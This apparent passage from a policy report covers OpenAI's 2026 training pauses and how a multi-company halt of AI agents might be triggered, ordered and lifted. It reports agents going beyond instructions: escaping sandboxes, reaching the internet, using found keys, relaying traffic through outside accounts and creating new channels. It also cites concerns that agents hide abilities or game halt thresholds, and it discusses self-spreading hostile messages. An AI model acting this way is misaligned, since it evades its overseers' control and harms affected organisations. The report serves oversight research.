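OpenAI paused again in September, and news reports gave different reasons. On Friday 25 September, it disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents found keys for a Department of Education data service but collected only public information. In another, agents took public information from the SEC's website and posted it elsewhere. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to pause hours after the disclosure.

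Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead links the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. This explanation fits better because the government incidents were months old, while the September incident suggested that the containment OpenAI had rebuilt after July still had gaps. OpenAI may also have decided on the pause before it became public, which could explain the timing in the first report.

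The pause was also wider than the first reports suggested. They mentioned only the training of OpenAI's latest models, but when work resumed on 23 October, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* listed both reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its most advanced models.

In September OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It restarted about four weeks after the news of the pause. During the overhaul, OpenAI moved training of its most advanced models to environments with no internet access, then had its strongest models try to break out. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these test agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

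This was a much better test than the one in early July, when OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and let the agents find the next one. But it can't rule out other routes, and OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

### How do these stops compare with trading halts?

OpenAI's response on 19 July took about as long as the shutdown of BNB Chain in 2022, and far longer than a trading halt. The times below start from different events, so the comparison is only rough:

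| Stop | Clock starts when | Time until the stop |
|---|---|---|
| LULD pause | A stock gets stuck at the edge of its price band | 15 seconds |
| US futures, March 2020 | The stock market halts | About 1 minute |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | The faulty router starts trading | 45 minutes |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | The first theft takes place | Up to 325 minutes |
| OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | The security alert sounds | 334 minutes |
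| OpenAI, the same stop | Agents regain internet access on 8 July | Over 11 days |

OpenAI spent only about 2% of those 11 days deciding what to do after the alert. It was unaware of the problem for the rest, so a faster way to stop the agents would have made little difference without earlier detection. An exchange has an easier task because it already records every trade and knows which price to watch.

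OpenAI's stops also lasted much longer than trading halts. Trading can resume after a few minutes if buyers have returned, but OpenAI had to rebuild the systems that its agents had escaped from. This took weeks, and OpenAI describes the cost and delay to its research as significant.

These stops were possible because one company, OpenAI, controlled the agents, the computers they ran on and the models behind them. It could end a run or lock away a model without asking anyone else, whereas BNB Chain depended on its validators.

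OpenAI did not control everything the agents had used. They had used accounts on other companies' services to store files and relay traffic, and OpenAI had to arrange for some of the files to be removed. Wu and colleagues describe a separate episode in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki. OpenAI could stop such agents, but their posts would stay on the wiki for others to read.

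Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems but, unlike OpenAI, could not end their runs. Until 20 July, it did not know whose agents they were.

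## How could a halt across many companies' AI agents be designed, and who could order it?

OpenAI could stop its agents because it controlled them all, but nobody has that control when a failure spreads among agents with thousands of owners. Researchers and central bankers have suggested ways to stop such agents but have left most of the details open.

### What have people proposed?

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most explicit account of a halt in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They consider what might happen if general intelligence emerged from many specialised agents working together instead of from one powerful model. They want such agents to trade services inside a controlled market with several tiers of circuit breaker. The mildest would raise the cost of transactions or limit how often a few fast-moving agents can call other software. The strongest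 would pause all "non-essential" activity. A halt would alert analysts, and full operation would resume once they had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

The proposal sets no thresholds and doesn't specify which activities are essential. It is also meant for a future market that admits only agents with a registered legal owner, whereas today anyone can connect an OpenClaw agent to the internet.

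Largely the same group wrote about permanent barriers in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They worry that a flash crash among trading agents could spill over into the human economy, and suggest giving agents their own currency. Suppose agents pay each other in computing credits. If the credits collapse in value, their holders lose money, but the collapse spreads further only if people can exchange credits for dollars. A switch that stops those exchanges is therefore a natural way to contain it. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a market with no links to the outside would be useless. A separate currency also would not stop a hostile message.

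Reid and colleagues start with limits a company can set for its own agents, such as a cap on how often each one may act or how much it may spend. For failures that spread between companies, they call for halts that work on many platforms at once and a way to restore earlier versions of shared tool registries. Each of these measures has a precedent in finance or computer security, but nobody has combined them for AI agents.

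The Bank of England has raised the idea of a market-wide stop. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She proposed using simulations like Project Logos to explore whether markets need a circuit breaker or kill switch for use if faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown". She did not describe a mechanism.

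Her colleague Jonathan Hall returned to the risks on 11 November in a speech titled *Principals and Agents*. He warned that AI trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). A halt triggered by falling prices would probably miss collusion, which can keep prices unusually steady.

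### What could trigger a halt without a price?

*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests watching for a sudden rise in transactions between agents, a group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly created tools. All of these can have harmless causes. For example, transactions jump when concert tickets go on sale, and a new AI model may lead to thousands of new tools in a day. A hostile message that spreads through ordinary conversation might not show up in any of these measures.

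It may be better to use different measures for different failures. If the same new instruction appears in the settings of many unrelated agents, a message is probably replicating. If purchasing agents at many companies suddenly order the same part, they may be reacting to a false stock record.

Someone would have to collect this information. Reid and colleagues describe research on mapping which agents influence which others and looking for unusual concentrations. The operator of a single marketplace could do this, but on the open internet no single platform carries all the agents' interactions. Companies could pool their observations, though methods for doing so are at an early stage. Agents may also start writing to each other in compressed formats that people can't read, which would make hostile messages harder to recognise.

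Even an accurate monitor would produce false alarms because it would check so often. A monitor that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so a false alarm on one check in 100,000 would mean about five a year. If every alarm triggered a halt and one real emergency occurred each year, about five of every six halts would be mistakes.

Requiring two measures to cross their thresholds together would reduce false alarms. If each were checked once a minute and gave a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, independently of the other, both would do so together only about once in 19,000 years. In practice they would not be independent, because a busy day raises many measures at once. This is an argument for tiers, in which a single sensitive measure could slow down a few agents, but stopping all of them would require stronger evidence.

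### Where would the switch be?

An agent depends on several companies, and each of them could cut it off:

| Who stops it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every agent using its models, whoever owns it | Agents using other models |
| Hosting company | Agents on its computers | Agents that people run on their own machines |
| Messaging service or tool marketplace | Contact through that service | Contact through all others |
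| Payment network | Agents' purchases | Anything that costs nothing |
| Issuer of agents' identity credentials | Dealings with anyone who checks credentials | Agents without credentials, and dealings with anyone who doesn't check |

Model providers can reach the most agents with the least effort. But owners may have set their agents to switch to a second provider when the first fails, so providers would have to act together. Providers also have no control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Breeden said that open models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that people can break their safeguards. A new ability that a provider can switch off today may therefore be running on private computers within a year.

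Payment networks are a promising place for a narrower halt. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets an agent pay with its owner's card. The shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase. A network with this information could in principle refuse agents' payments while still accepting people's.

Identity credentials would give a more general switch if most agents had them. The standards exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted organisation that issues credentials to agents, and no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. An issuer could make credentials expire after an hour and stop renewing them in an emergency, but this is awkward for agents that run for months.

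Stopping an agent may also fail to stop the other agents it has given tasks to. If an AI travel agent has asked another company's agent to book a hotel, that booking can go ahead after the first agent stops. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore calls for records of every task an agent has passed to another agent.

No single switch would reach every agent, but a halt can work without reaching them all. In the earlier example, each message has 20 readers and R is 2.14. If providers stop 80% of all agents, only four of the 20 readers remain active, R drops to 0.43, and the spread dies out among the rest. The threshold is the same as for immunity, so a halt has to cover more than 53% of agents here, or more than 90% if R were 10. But if the agents still running belong to hobbyists and mostly talk to each other, R in that group could still be 2.14.

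### How wide should the stop be, and how long?

Hospitals and payment systems are the obvious candidates for an exemption from a halt. Exempting particular tasks would be safer than exempting whole organisations. A hospital might need the agent that warns nurses about dangerous drug combinations, but the agent that negotiates the price of gloves could be paused. The exempt agent should also stop reading messages from outside the hospital. Otherwise it could receive a hostile instruction and pass it on during the halt, and every owner would have a reason to call its agents essential.

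*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes dividing agents into compartments and sending requests between compartments through slow, monitored gateways. As a step between isolation and a full pause, operators could close the gateways and let agents keep working inside their compartments. A failure would keep spreading inside any compartment it had already reached, but it would not enter new ones unless agents found a way around the gateways.

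Critics can fairly object that even a short pause would hurt people who depend on agents. Part of the answer is that these people need a backup anyway, because an outage or the spreading failure could stop the same agents. Breeden asked whether banks should have fully separate backup systems, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme arranged in 2022. She was talking about cyber attacks, but the same backups would make a halt less harmful. This answer is weaker if organisations no longer employ anyone who can do the agents' work by hand.

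The cost also limits how long a pause should last. Suppose a full pause costs $100 million an hour and an uncontained outbreak would cost $2 billion. A one-hour pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing the outbreak. If one alarm in six is real and a pause prevents half of the real outbreaks, that chance is about 8%. This justifies a one-hour pause but not a two-hour pause, which would need a chance of more than 10%. Extending the pause therefore requires better evidence than the original alarm.

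Operators could make each stop expire unless someone renews it. An automatic stop might last ten minutes. A duty officer could extend it to two hours, and only a panel of operators and outside experts could extend it beyond that. On blockchains, appointed councils typically took 60 to 90 minutes to stop an attack, so the panel would have time to meet within those two hours.

### Is it better to isolate some agents or stop them all?

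Isolation interrupts far less work than a full pause if defenders can recognise the compromised agents. Suppose 1,400 of 100,000 agents are compromised, and a detector flags 90% of them along with 2% of the sound ones. Isolating every flagged agent stops 1,260 compromised agents and 1,972 sound ones. Isolating them for an hour loses about 3,200 agent-hours of work, compared with 100,000 for a full pause.

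The detector has missed 140 compromised agents. If it runs only once and their number doubles every ten minutes, there will be 1,400 again after 33 minutes. If it keeps running and catches 90% of new cases before they pass the message on, R falls from 2.14 to 0.21 and the outbreak ends. Catching more than 53% in time would be enough to end the outbreak.

Acting fast enough may be the hardest part of a halt, since one agent in the *AgentWorm* tests passed on the hostile message in under two minutes. The copies of the message that the detector misses may also contain wording it can't recognise. If so, the detector will also miss the agents those copies compromise, and its success rate will fall as the outbreak goes on.

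Sometimes defenders can remove a tool that many agents share instead of halting the agents. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an attacker who hides an instruction in a popular tool in a public registry. Within hours, the instruction is running in agents at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with each other. The registry can withdraw the tool, and agents can refuse any version without the publisher's digital signature. These steps protect agents that have not yet used the altered tool, but those that have still need cleaning.

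A full pause is still needed when there is no working detector, or no compromised agent to isolate. Defenders could also use a pause to build and test a detector, then restart the agents and isolate any it flags. If the detector can't reach the required 53%, they would have to lower R another way before restarting.

### What should operators show before restarting?

Tomašev and colleagues would allow a restart after analysts have classified and contained the problem. If testers find a serious flaw, they would keep agents apart long enough to install a fix and, where appropriate, recertify the agents. But certification can't prove that an agent is safe. Reid and colleagues point out that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out if the agent has a reason to hide it.

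A more practical standard would be to estimate how many compromised agents remain and show that the network can tolerate them. Suppose inspectors check 3,000 of 100,000 agents at random and find no copies of the hostile message. A statistical rule of thumb is to divide three by the sample size, which gives 0.1%, so the inspectors can be about 95% confident that at most 100 of all the agents are still compromised.

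This would not justify restarting under the old conditions, because even one copy would probably start a new outbreak. If the platform first cuts the number of readers per message from 20 to five, 100 remaining copies would lead to about 215 compromises in all, which operators might accept. They could also restart 5,000 agents at a time, so that each batch would contain at most about five compromised agents if the estimate is right.

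All this depends on inspectors recognising every copy they see and owners allowing inspections. Companies might agree to them as a condition of rejoining the network, but people who run agents at home may refuse.

Releasing a fix can create new problems. Breeden warned that attackers can study a software patch to work out which flaw it repairs, so owners who restart without the patch may be in more danger than before. Patches can also break things, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Trying the fix on a small group first would reduce that risk but would lengthen the pause.

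Operators also have to deal with half-finished work. An agent paused after paying a bill but before recording the payment might pay it again when it restarts. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends procedures that let agents resume safely, partly because some halts will turn out to be false alarms.

### Could people exploit the halt?

An attacker who set off a full pause could stop thousands of companies' agents without compromising any of them. Imitating the signs of an outbreak may be easier than causing one. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or about 88 agents per owner. If a halt began whenever 1,000 agents reported the same suspicious message, about a dozen average owners could trigger it together, or one owner could do so alone by registering enough agents.

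Counting verified owners instead of agents would make a false halt harder to trigger, as would requiring evidence from several companies' own records, which an attacker can't create just by opening accounts. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that agents pay a deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks and lose it if they act maliciously. Operators could ask for a similar deposit from anyone who reports an outbreak, but honest people might then hesitate to report one. Any check that makes a false halt harder will also tend to delay a real one. With tiers, a hoax would at first only slow some agents down, and staff would have time to investigate before anyone stopped the rest.

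The attacker might also want a pause because it would stop the defenders' agents. Hugging Face, for example, used its own AI to detect and analyse the July 2026 intrusion. Defenders' agents therefore need an exemption, but with especially strict limits on what they read, because an attacker who compromised one could keep using it during the pause.

Owners might also rush to finish their business before a halt, which is called the magnet effect in markets. An owner who fears being locked out for two hours may tell an agent to place all its orders now. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, and recommend hiding the trigger conditions and changing them. Hidden triggers make a rush harder to plan, but they also keep owners from easily checking that a halt was justified. Operators could give the current thresholds to an independent auditor and publish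 them after each halt.

In a tiered system, the first tier would warn everyone that a full pause might follow, which could lead agents to rush to act before it. If that tier limits how fast agents can act, they can't rush much. Operators could also save the orders waiting when the pause began and process them first afterwards, so that nobody loses their place.

Activity may also move to channels that are still open, as when sterling trading continued elsewhere after the futures market paused in 2016. Agents may also create new channels. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents were asked to contact agents outside it. The agents built a public contact page on the code-sharing site GitHub and added themselves to directories of agents. Blocking a list of known channels would not prevent agents from creating new ones during a halt, but stopping the agents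 themselves would. A halt should therefore rely as far as possible on model providers and hosting companies to stop agents, and use channel blocking for the agents those companies can't reach.

No single company can close all the routes. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes an agent market's openness as the result of many people's choices, which no single actor controls. A company that disconnects its agents while competitors stay connected loses business to them, and its customers may still suffer from the outbreak. Countries face the same problem, and *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends common international standards so that harmful agents have no safe haven.

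### Who could give the order?

Who can order a halt depends on who governs the agents. A company can stop its own agents. In a marketplace where several companies have agreed to common rules, those rules can let the operator suspend every company's agents. Reid and colleagues conclude that nobody has the standing to enforce a shutdown of all agents on the open internet.

An operator that could stop a large share of the agents might still hesitate for fear of lawsuits. If a model provider cut off every agent using its models, for example, customers might sue over missed orders or spoiled goods. Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear what legal protection an operator would have for such an interruption, and that no standards body had brought operators together to plan one. They left it to lawyers and regulators to determine how existing law applies.

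US trading halts work because every venue has agreed to obey the same signal. Model providers could similarly write into their contracts that they may suspend agents when an agreed body declares an emergency, which should prevent many disputes with paying customers. These contracts would not bind someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Officials would probably need a legal power to order those agents shut down, and they would still have to find the computers running them.

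Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, might capture a central enforcement system and disable it or turn it against others. They also want several independent bodies to have the authority to intervene, including some automated systems that can react faster than people. One way to combine these aims would be to let any one body order a short halt of, say, ten minutes, but require a majority to extend it. A captured body could then cause only ten minutes of disruption at a time, and the others could suspend its access if it did so repeatedly.

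Finance may be the easiest place to start, because exchanges already have halts and regulators already supervise the firms. The Bank of England's public position has changed quickly. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank became concerned, he said, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. That approach suits a risk that builds over months but would be too slow for one that doubles every ten minutes.

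By 30 September 2026, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions interact or respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Breeden had said in June that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. If so, people would have to agree before an emergency on when to stop the agents and who may do it.
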